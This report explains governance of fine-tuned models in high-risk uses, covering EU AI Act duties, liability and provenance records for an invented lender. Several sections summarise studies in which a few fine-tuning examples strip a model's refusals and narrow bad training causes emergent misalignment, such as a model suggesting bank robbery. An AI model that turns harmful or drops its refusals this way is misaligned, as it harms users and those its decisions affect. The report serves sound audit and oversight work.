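# Governance and Audit of Fine-Tuned Models in High-Risk Uses: Provenance, Data Review, Checkpoint Access and Human Review

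## What is a fine-tuned domain model, and why is approval of its base model not enough?

A domain model is an AI model trained or adapted for work in one field, such as medicine, lending or law. Building one from scratch costs more than most organisations can justify, so they usually fine-tune a general-purpose language model, which means training it further on examples from their own field. A hospital might use its discharge letters, and a bank might use its old loan files. If the resulting model helps decide who gets a loan or a job, the European Union's AI Act treats the system as high-risk and attaches strict duties to it.

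Governance of a fine-tuned model covers the records its makers keep, their checks on the training data, the rules on who may access the stored model files, and the point at which a person must review a decision. An auditor later tests whether all of that happened. Much of the difficulty arises because fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so good test results for the original model are weak evidence about the version in use.

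### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with input text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers start with random weights, run the model over text, measure how badly it predicted each token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This long first stage is called pre-training. In a second stage, called safety training or alignment, developers train the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. The resulting model is the base model for any organisation that then adopts it for its own purposes. If the developer has put the weights online for download, it is also an open-weight model.

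Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the organisation wants. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) expresses the goal of this training as a formula. Training adjusts Δθ to minimise the sum of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) over all examples, where θ is the base model's weights, Δθ the change to them, sᵢ the standing instruction to the model, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the desired answer. This makes the desired answers as probable as possible. The sum has no term for preserving the model's other behaviour, so training can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests if the new examples change the weights those refusals depend on.

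A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A training run often produces several, and the team picks one to deploy. Anyone with a copy of the file can use the model and train it further.

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the new checkpoint is as large as the old one. A method that needs less computing power freezes the base weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and trains two smaller ones, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained adapters that came to between 0.24% and 0.41% of the models'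 weights. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), one fine-tune on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop, so a business unit could do the same without telling the risk department.

### The scale of modifications

Organisations can also adapt a model without training it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg arrange the methods on a scale from light to heavy customisation.

| Method | What the organisation changes | Base model's weights |
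|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The wording of the request | Unchanged |
| Settings such as "temperature" | How much randomness goes into the output | Unchanged |
| Retrieval | The documents the system looks up and adds to the request | Unchanged |
| Custom GPTs | Prompts and retrieval, combined in a ready-made tool | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning, including adapters | The model itself, by training on new data | Changed, or added to |
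| Distillation | A smaller new model that learns to imitate the large one | Replaced by a new set |

The important distinction here is between custom GPTs and fine-tuned models. A bank that writes its credit policy into the prompt, or has the system look the policy up, still uses the weights that the developer tested. Such a system can still cause harm. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving outdated documentation, but in that case someone can find the old document and replace it. Fine-tuning spreads what the model learns across millions of weights, where nobody can read it directly, and the usual remedies are to retrain the model or return to an earlier checkpoint.

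Their practical advice is to test twice. The developer of the base model tests it in a generic setting, and whoever adapts it tests the adapted version in the setting where it will work. They also want someone to keep the base version, so that an investigator with a harmful output in hand can put the same input to both models and see whether the fault was there from the start. (Whether the adapting organisation also becomes a "provider" in the legal sense is a separate matter.)

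### An invented lender

A hypothetical European lender downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. The lender fine-tunes it for three passes over 400,000 past loan files of about 500 tokens each. The resulting model reads a new application and recommends approval or refusal.

The files add up to 200 million tokens, so three passes over them make 600 million, or 1/25,000 of the base model's pre-training data. Experiments from the last three years suggest that even this little fine-tuning can change a model considerably, so the developer's published safety tests may not hold for the lender's version.

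### How little training it takes

Qi's team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which were current in 2023. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers graded 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for under $0.20. The Llama model's rate rose from 0.3% to 50%.

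No lender would knowingly train on such pairs, so two of the team's other experiments are more relevant here. In one, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no toxic words and only taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried had flagged the data. The other experiment used Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and one pass raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The models are old and the exact figures are out of date, but newer models still show the effect.

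### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for general bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow fault.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to fields closer to the lender's. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, including health, law and personal finance, with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any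 of the areas caused misalignment, but correct advice did not. One model, trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, so a reviewer who only skims the data could miss the problem.

Other groups have measured this effect in open-weight models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but over 40% of its answers were misaligned after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%.

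I think most readers of the full record would say the lender should worry less than those figures suggest, because the data in these experiments were uniformly bad by design. *Activation Oracles* (2025) made half the training set ordinary chat, and only one of its six models showed significant misalignment, at 18%. Wang and colleagues also tried data that people had written in the normal course of things, which produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. And 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the damage from the insecure code. Old loan files are human records with some bad decisions among many sound ones. A lender that trains on them probably has more to fear from a more ordinary failure, in which the model gets better at the job but worse at a related task.

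### Ordinary data in medicine, law and finance

The closest real parallel to the lender shows this duller failure. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. On general tests, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that many reviewers would accept. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers with justifications that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

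The fair-lending test seems to have used only 24 prompts, because every percentage the study reports for it is a multiple of one twenty-fourth. If so, the lost refusals amount to two answers and the extra biased answers to seven. The base model also did poorly on this test, and the study's authors work for Lexsi Labs, which licenses the repair tool they were demonstrating. Still, the study shows the pattern to look for, since the general test score barely changed while results on the test that mattered for lending got worse.

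In a broader comparison in the same paper, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and field. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the lender's model, it fell by 28.4 percentage points after legal training, 23.8 after medical training and only 2.8 after mathematics. The refusal rate also varied greatly with the benchmark used. The medical version refused 79.5% of harmful prompts on one standard benchmark and 22.1% on another.

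Paramkusham found milder effects. Across 216 runs in healthcare, law and finance, using models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning made the two safety-trained models answer an average of only 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful requests, and 10.3 points more in the worst case. Truthfulness went both ways: Gemma-2 2B lost about 10–13% of its score after healthcare and finance training, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly after law and finance training. The two studies differ in model size, data and scoring, so no single factor explains the gap between their results. Scoring errors can also badly distort results. An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training had made the Llama model comply with 70% of harmful requests, when the true figure was about 10%. The scoring software had missed refusals because it searched for phrases like "I can't" with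 a straight apostrophe, while the model used a curly one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the verdict on a fine-tuned model can change with the benchmark and the automated judge.

The most direct comparisons of fine-tuned models with their bases come from medicine. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it on clinical cases, written first as tidy notes and then as patients might tell them. All seven models in the study picked out 92.5% to 95% of the relevant facts in the tidy notes. When a patient's story contradicted the laboratory results, the fine-tuned version abandoned half of its correct judgments, compared with 27% for its base. Changing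 only a patient's sex, age or place of residence biased the fine-tuned version's judgment in 13 of 40 pairs and the base's in 6 of 40. This second difference could be due to chance, because the reported significance test compares the fine-tuned model with other companies' models, not with its base. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese multi-turn test of medical ethics, also found lower safety scores after medical fine-tuning, in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their bases and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training, which does not show that the training made them less safe.

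The direction and size of the change in safety depend on the model, the data and the test, and nobody can yet predict them for a given fine-tune. This is nearly as much of a problem for governance as a guaranteed loss of safety would be. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and describes the changes as unpredictable. It also points out that safety assessments typically cover only the base model. Language is a further complication for a European lender, which may serve customers in several languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that harmless training data in nine languages raised compliance with unsafe prompts as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages of training and testing. *Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the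 safety tests in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the training data.

### Four safeguards

Testing the fine-tuned version is therefore the minimum. Around it, organisations can put four safeguards, each aimed at a different failure.

A provenance record documents the base model, data, training runs, tests and approvals, so that if a model misbehaves, people can trace which step caused it. The problem often starts with the base model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of 500 popular models and found that users often cannot tell where a model's safety behaviour comes from.

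Legal review of the training data is meant to stop an organisation from training on records it had no right to use, or on records that carry personal details and past discrimination into the model. Personal details may also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 real customer-support exchanges cut firm refusals of such requests from 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the personal data was left in.

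Controlling access to the checkpoints guards against theft and tampering. This matters because a stored model may contain memorised pieces of its training data, and the ten-example experiments showed that a person with access can retrain it with very few examples.

A model can pass every test and still make the wrong decision about an applicant. Human review, with a right of appeal, is meant for these cases, and the reviewer must have the authority, information and time to change the decision.

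## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model, and how do the duties differ from those on a general-purpose model?

In the European Union, the developer of the base model and the organisation that adapts it usually share responsibility for the result. The AI Act divides their duties by separating models from systems. A model is the set of weights, and a system is the model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a loan officer's screen and a connection to the applicant's file. The law regulates systems by their risk and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

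An organisation that fine-tunes a model therefore faces two legal tests. It becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it has changed the original enough, and the provider of a high-risk system if it builds one for a use on the Act's list. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the two providers can be different firms. This is the case for the hypothetical lender, which falls far short of the first test but clearly meets the second.

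### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list all those tasks, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a stand-in, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech, for example, is too narrow to count, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

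The Act does not specify how much fine-tuning turns a general-purpose model into a new one with a new provider. In the Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.) The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

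The threshold is a fraction of the original model's compute because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would treat two firms that trained on identical data differently just because one started with a larger model. The Commission also reasons that a firm that uses a third of the original compute has probably trained on a lot of new data, so it makes sense to ask that firm about copyright.

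If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a cutoff of one-third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

A modifier that becomes the provider of the modified model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

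A firm cannot avoid provider status by keeping the model in-house. The Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a firm uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU, and lending decisions presumably qualify. If a firm fine-tunes through a developer's online service and never holds the weights, authorities must decide case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

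These guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The lender's sum

For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

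For the lender, P is 8 billion in both cases. D is 15 trillion for the base model and 600 million for the fine-tuning.

- Base model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning used 0.004% of the original model's training compute, far below the 33% threshold. To reach the threshold, the lender would have to go through its loan files 25,000 times instead of three. If the developer had never disclosed its training data and the lender had to use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²², that threshold would still be more than 1,100 times the compute the lender used. The 30% error that the guidelines allow in such estimates would not change the result. Training an adapter instead of all the weights would lower the lender's compute further.

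So the base model is a general-purpose model, its developer is the provider, and the lender owes nothing at this level.

### At system level, purpose decides

The other test depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, not on compute. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

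Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system already on the market or in service, so that a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few job candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening. In their reading, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand and the rest of the process uses no AI. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also describes systems that move into a higher risk tier when repurposed, and advises firms to work out beforehand which changes would have that effect.

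Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems, this is because a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

The invented lender is a provider under the ordinary definition because it built the first system around the downloaded weights and put that system into service under its own name. It does not need Article 25(1)(c) to become one, since that rule concerns an existing system and the lender downloaded only weights. It would still be the provider if it had built the same credit tool on the base model without fine-tuning.

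A firm can also become a provider by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system, or by making a substantial modification to one. Hacker and Holweg would extend the naming rule to general-purpose models by analogy, so that a company offering its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. They suggest using a neutral name such as "UnicornGPT", which is an easy precaution. Article 25(1)(a) covers only high-risk systems, so theirs is a cautious reading, and no court has confirmed it.

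### The duties compared

The lender builds and uses its system, so it is both a provider and a deployer. The table summarizes the main duties for each role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest changes in the text of the Act.

| Who | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53(1)(a) | Document training, testing and evaluation for the authorities |
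| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53(1)(b) | Give documentation to firms that build systems on the model |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content |
| The same, with systemic risk | 55 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
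| Provider of a high-risk system | 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 10 | Use suitable training and test data, and examine them for bias |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it current |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 12 | Build in automatic logging |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's limits |
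| Provider of a high-risk system | 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 16 | Complete the conformity assessment, register the system, correct faults |
| Provider of a high-risk system | 17 | Run a quality management system |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs |
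| Certain deployers, including those that assess credit | 27 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 86 | Explain the system's role in a significant decision to the person affected, on request |

The lender must meet all the high-risk duties from Article 9 onward. The developer of its base model has only the four duties in Article 53 (fewer if the licence is open), because the model's training compute, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, is well below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. None of those four duties requires the developer to show that the model is accurate or fair for a particular use, which it could hardly do without knowing how people will use the model. The Act leaves the firm that chooses the use to show this.

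Enforcement follows the same division. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer of the base model, while national authorities supervise the lender. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the system only if the same company or corporate group had made them, and even then with certain exceptions, such as sectors with their own supervisors. Small and medium-sized firms, and a new class of slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form for the documentation required by Article 11.

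Provider status is expensive, and firms arrange their business to avoid it. Hacker and Holweg think they are right to do so. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, describes Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI tools to banks and insurers. The company leaves the language model unchanged, does not train on client data and excludes high-risk uses. In its usual arrangement with clients, it regards itself, on legal advice, as a distributor, which has lighter duties than a provider. A lender that wants a model to assess applicants cannot use this approach, because assessing them is itself a high-risk use.

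### What the base model's developer owes the lender

To document and test its system, the lender needs information that only the developer can provide, such as how it trained the base model and where the model tends to fail. Article 53(1)(b) entitles firms that build systems on a general-purpose model to that kind of documentation.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must license the model so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it free of charge. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, usage, capabilities and limitations. Some models commonly called "open" do not qualify because their licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission above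 a certain number of users. The lender should read the licence before it picks a model, because its right to information from the developer depends partly on the licence terms.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text, exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. On this wording, a developer with an open licence can lawfully withhold its Article 53 documentation and still need a written agreement with the lender.

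It is hard to see how a lender that downloads a model file from a public website could meet this requirement, because it has nobody to sign with. The licence might count as the agreement, but standard open-source licences contain no promise of help. Article 25(4) also binds both sides, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added it to the duties whose breach can bring a fine. The lender could therefore be at fault for lacking an agreement that it had no practical way of getting. The same regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how Article 25 applies, and this is one of the points they most need to settle. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms.

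The rules are more favourable to a firm that takes over a finished system and changes its purpose. Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must cooperate with the new provider by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably add this to their terms, since it protects them and has little downside.

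If the provider of a general-purpose model does not supply the information, a firm that builds on the model can lodge a reasoned complaint against the provider with the AI Office. That helps only if the provider has broken a duty, and an exempt open-source developer may not have. Nothing in Articles 9 to 17 releases the lender from its own obligations because the information is missing, so it would have to test the base model itself, choose one with better documentation, or drop the project.

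Endal and colleagues report that missing vendor documentation is already a problem. One IT company built a chatbot platform on GPT-4 and struggled to ensure that OpenAI delivered the documents it was supposed to. The company decided that it did not need them for compliance, since it had barely changed the model and had ruled out high-risk uses, but it kept its own technical records as a precaution. A lender using a model for a high-risk purpose could not reach the same conclusion so easily. A firm with any bargaining power would do better to agree on documentation by contract before it starts. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines contractual approaches for providers and licensees, and acknowledges at the outset that it is not always clear which of them must comply.

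### Does the compute threshold catch the right changes?

The one-third compute threshold misses changes that take little compute but can do great damage, as the ten-example experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A threshold low enough to cover those changes would also cover ordinary business users.

Endal and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a modifier may be unable to measure the compute used to train the original model, and that some ways of changing a model's behaviour involve no training.

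The Commission calls its compute threshold indicative and does not claim that it measures risk precisely. The underlying rule is still whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describes it as primarily forward-looking because firms may spend more compute on modifications in future. One early sign of this is an estimate, cited by Hacker and Holweg, that later training stages may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. A company that applied similar training to someone else's model could well cross the threshold.

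The weak threshold matters little for the lender, because its system is high-risk whatever the compute. It must therefore assess risks and test accuracy on the version it will actually use. The threshold leaves a gap when a modified model is dangerous but its use is not on the Act's high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg give the hypothetical example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful chatbot model on hate speech. Nobody would have to assess the new model's risks, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system, the original developer had no part in the change, and the modifier used too little compute to count as a provider. Hacker and Holweg find the same gap in less extreme cases, such as models fine-tuned on skewed data for car insurance or housing, neither of which they class as high-risk.

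### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Regulators could treat every fine-tune as a substantial change unless thorough testing shows that the risks have stayed the same. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning changes models unpredictably, but many small firms could not afford the tests. Regulators could instead judge whether a change is substantial by the amount of compute used, which is simpler but misses harmful changes that take little compute.

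The proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds a structured scan for what could go wrong. The scan borrows from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the compute threshold or if the scan reveals a major new risk, unless it can produce extensive evidence to the contrary.

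Whether fine-tuning passes the scan depends largely on the training data. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but using news reports about named people would not, because the model might then falsely accuse someone of a crime. A change that makes one risk worse would also be acceptable if it reduces several others, as long as those improvements matter most for the intended purpose.

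Old loan files could easily fail such a scan, since they may carry past discrimination into the model. The lender would then be the provider of both a modified general-purpose model and a high-risk system. The extra work would be modest, because the model-level duties cover only the modification and the lender must already document its training data. The most awkward addition would be publishing a summary of that data.

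The proposal catches dangers that the compute threshold cannot, but a scan depends on someone foreseeing the harm, and few people would foresee emergent misalignment from the training data. To be reliable, a scan would need tests of the finished model, which would bring back much of the burden the proposal was meant to avoid. It would also remove some of the certainty that makes a numerical threshold attractive.

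It is also a proposal that the Commission's guidelines do not include. Endal and colleagues describe two courses for firms in the meantime. A cautious firm assumes that any adaptation might make it a provider and keeps records accordingly. A more pragmatic firm accepts the duties only if the model has clearly changed or the adaptation meets the compute threshold, and prepares to defend that judgment. The cautious course adds little work for the lender, whose high-risk duties already require most of the same paperwork.

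### Who pays when a modified model causes harm

Compliance with the AI Act does not determine who must compensate a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

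Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial modification" should mean the same in the directive as in the AI Act. A modifier that becomes a new provider would then automatically count as a new manufacturer if it also meets the directive's other conditions. It would be liable only for defects that originate in the part it changed. That limit suits a machine with a replaced motor better than a neural network, in which fine-tuning may have changed every weight. They therefore propose assigning liability by what caused the harmful output. If the original model does not produce that output at a statistically significant rate, the fault lies with the modification. If it does, the original provider is liable. If both the original model and the modification contributed, the victim may be able to claim the whole loss from either party.

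The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It would therefore matter a great deal to a hospital whose fine-tuned model contributed to a patient's injury, but it would rarely help someone whom the hypothetical lender wrongly refused a loan.

An applicant who was unfairly refused would rely on national law instead. According to Hacker and Holweg, liability in discrimination cases is strict, so a firm that contributed significantly to the discrimination is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A breach of the AI Act can also support a claim for damages in countries such as Germany, where the law compensates people harmed by a breach of a rule meant to protect them.

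Outside discrimination law, a firm's duties can also grow after launch. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions that its software generated, once the company knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to firms that fine-tune generative models. Such a firm would have a weak defence if it ignored a credible complaint about its model's output.

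### When the duties apply

Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet the duties in Article 53 since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not change these duties.

They did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that firms need in order to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Union has now set two dates:

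- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, recruitment and life insurance.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A lender that builds on an older base model might therefore not receive the developer's documentation until August 2027, leaving only four months to use it.

The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties in Articles 8 to 27. Article 86, on explaining decisions to the people affected, is in a different chapter and kept its original date of August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

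If a firm puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after "significant changes" in its design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same reading. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes significantly.

This gives the lender a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028 and then change the model as little as possible. The advantage may not last, because a credit model trained on old loans gets worse as the economy changes, and retraining it could end the exemption. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply throughout.

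### The United States

American law has no close equivalent to this division between models and systems. Hacker and Holweg observed in 2025 that the United States had no dedicated federal AI legislation and that general tort law and product liability applied instead. More specific duties depend on the sector and the use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant its reasons, whether a fine-tuned model, a simple scorecard or a loan officer made the assessment. A company that sells diagnostic software may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration because the software is a medical device. Neither duty depends on how much compute was used for fine-tuning.

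## What should a provenance record contain?

A provenance record should let people who had no part in building a model find out, years later, where it came from and which version was involved in a particular decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the model recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters consider unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running that day, what prompt and settings it used, and who had approved it. Many organisations keep these facts in separate experiment logs, configuration files and email threads, so they struggle to reconstruct what happened.

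### A specimen record

The record below would answer such questions for the hypothetical lender. The names, dates and figures are all fictional.

| Field | The lender's entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Example-8B-Instruct, release 2.1, downloaded 3 March 2027, file hash 7d3f…a91c | Which weights did the lender start from? |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, full text saved with the model file | On what terms could the lender use and modify the model? |
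| Dataset | Loan files 2015–2024, version 4, hash 52be…07d4. Source: the lender's own loan system. Legal department approved use for training on 19 April 2027 | Whose records trained the model, and who allowed it? |
| Filtering | 431,000 files, minus 11,000 incomplete ones and 20,000 kept for testing, leaves 400,000 | What did the model never see? |
| Labelling | The desired answer is the loan officer's original decision | What did the model learn to imitate? |
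| Training | All weights trained, three passes, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 64, random seed 17, code version e41b9c | Could someone repeat the run? |
| Resulting checkpoint | CR-1.0, hash c608…3fe2 | Is the file in use the one that the lender tested? |
| Evaluation, base model then CR-1.0 | Agreement with loan officers on the test files: 61%, then 88%. Refusal of harmful requests: 93%, then 85% | Did fine-tuning cause a fault, or was it there before? |
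| Approval | M. Keller, head of credit risk, 6 December 2027, for consumer loans up to €25,000. Accepts the lower refusal rate until 30 June 2028 because staff cannot type their own requests to the model | Who accepted which risk, and for what use? |
| Decision log | Application 88412, 2 March 2028: CR-1.0, prompt template 4, temperature 0, recommended refusal | Which version assessed this applicant? |

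The record needs a hash as well as the model's name, because a developer can replace the files without changing the name. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one of the model's 8 billion weights would produce a different code. If the developer later announces a flaw in release 2.1, the lender can use the hash to check within minutes whether the flaw affects its own model.

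Many models available for download are modified versions of other models, and the entry for such a model should trace its lineage back to the original. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are of models that have been modified at least twice.

The dataset needs a version number and a hash of its own, because staff correct and extend loan databases all the time. Suppose the lender discovers that one branch had entered false incomes for years. The entry shows which models learned from those files. (It also shows who gave permission to use them, though not whether that permission was legally valid.)

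The entry on how the data was labelled is easy to leave out, but for a lender it may be the most informative one, because a description such as "trained on 400,000 loan files" could fit two different models. A model trained on loan officers' decisions will imitate the officers, including their prejudices. If it is trained on repayment histories instead, it will predict defaults, but its data will cover only people who got a loan.

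An approval entry needs to state who approved the model and for what use. If someone later uses CR-1.0 for mortgages, the entry shows that Keller never approved that use. The decision log also needs the prompt template and settings, because changing either can change the recommendation even if the weights stay the same. If the lender compresses the checkpoint to run it on cheaper hardware, the compressed copy is a new file and needs its own hash and tests.

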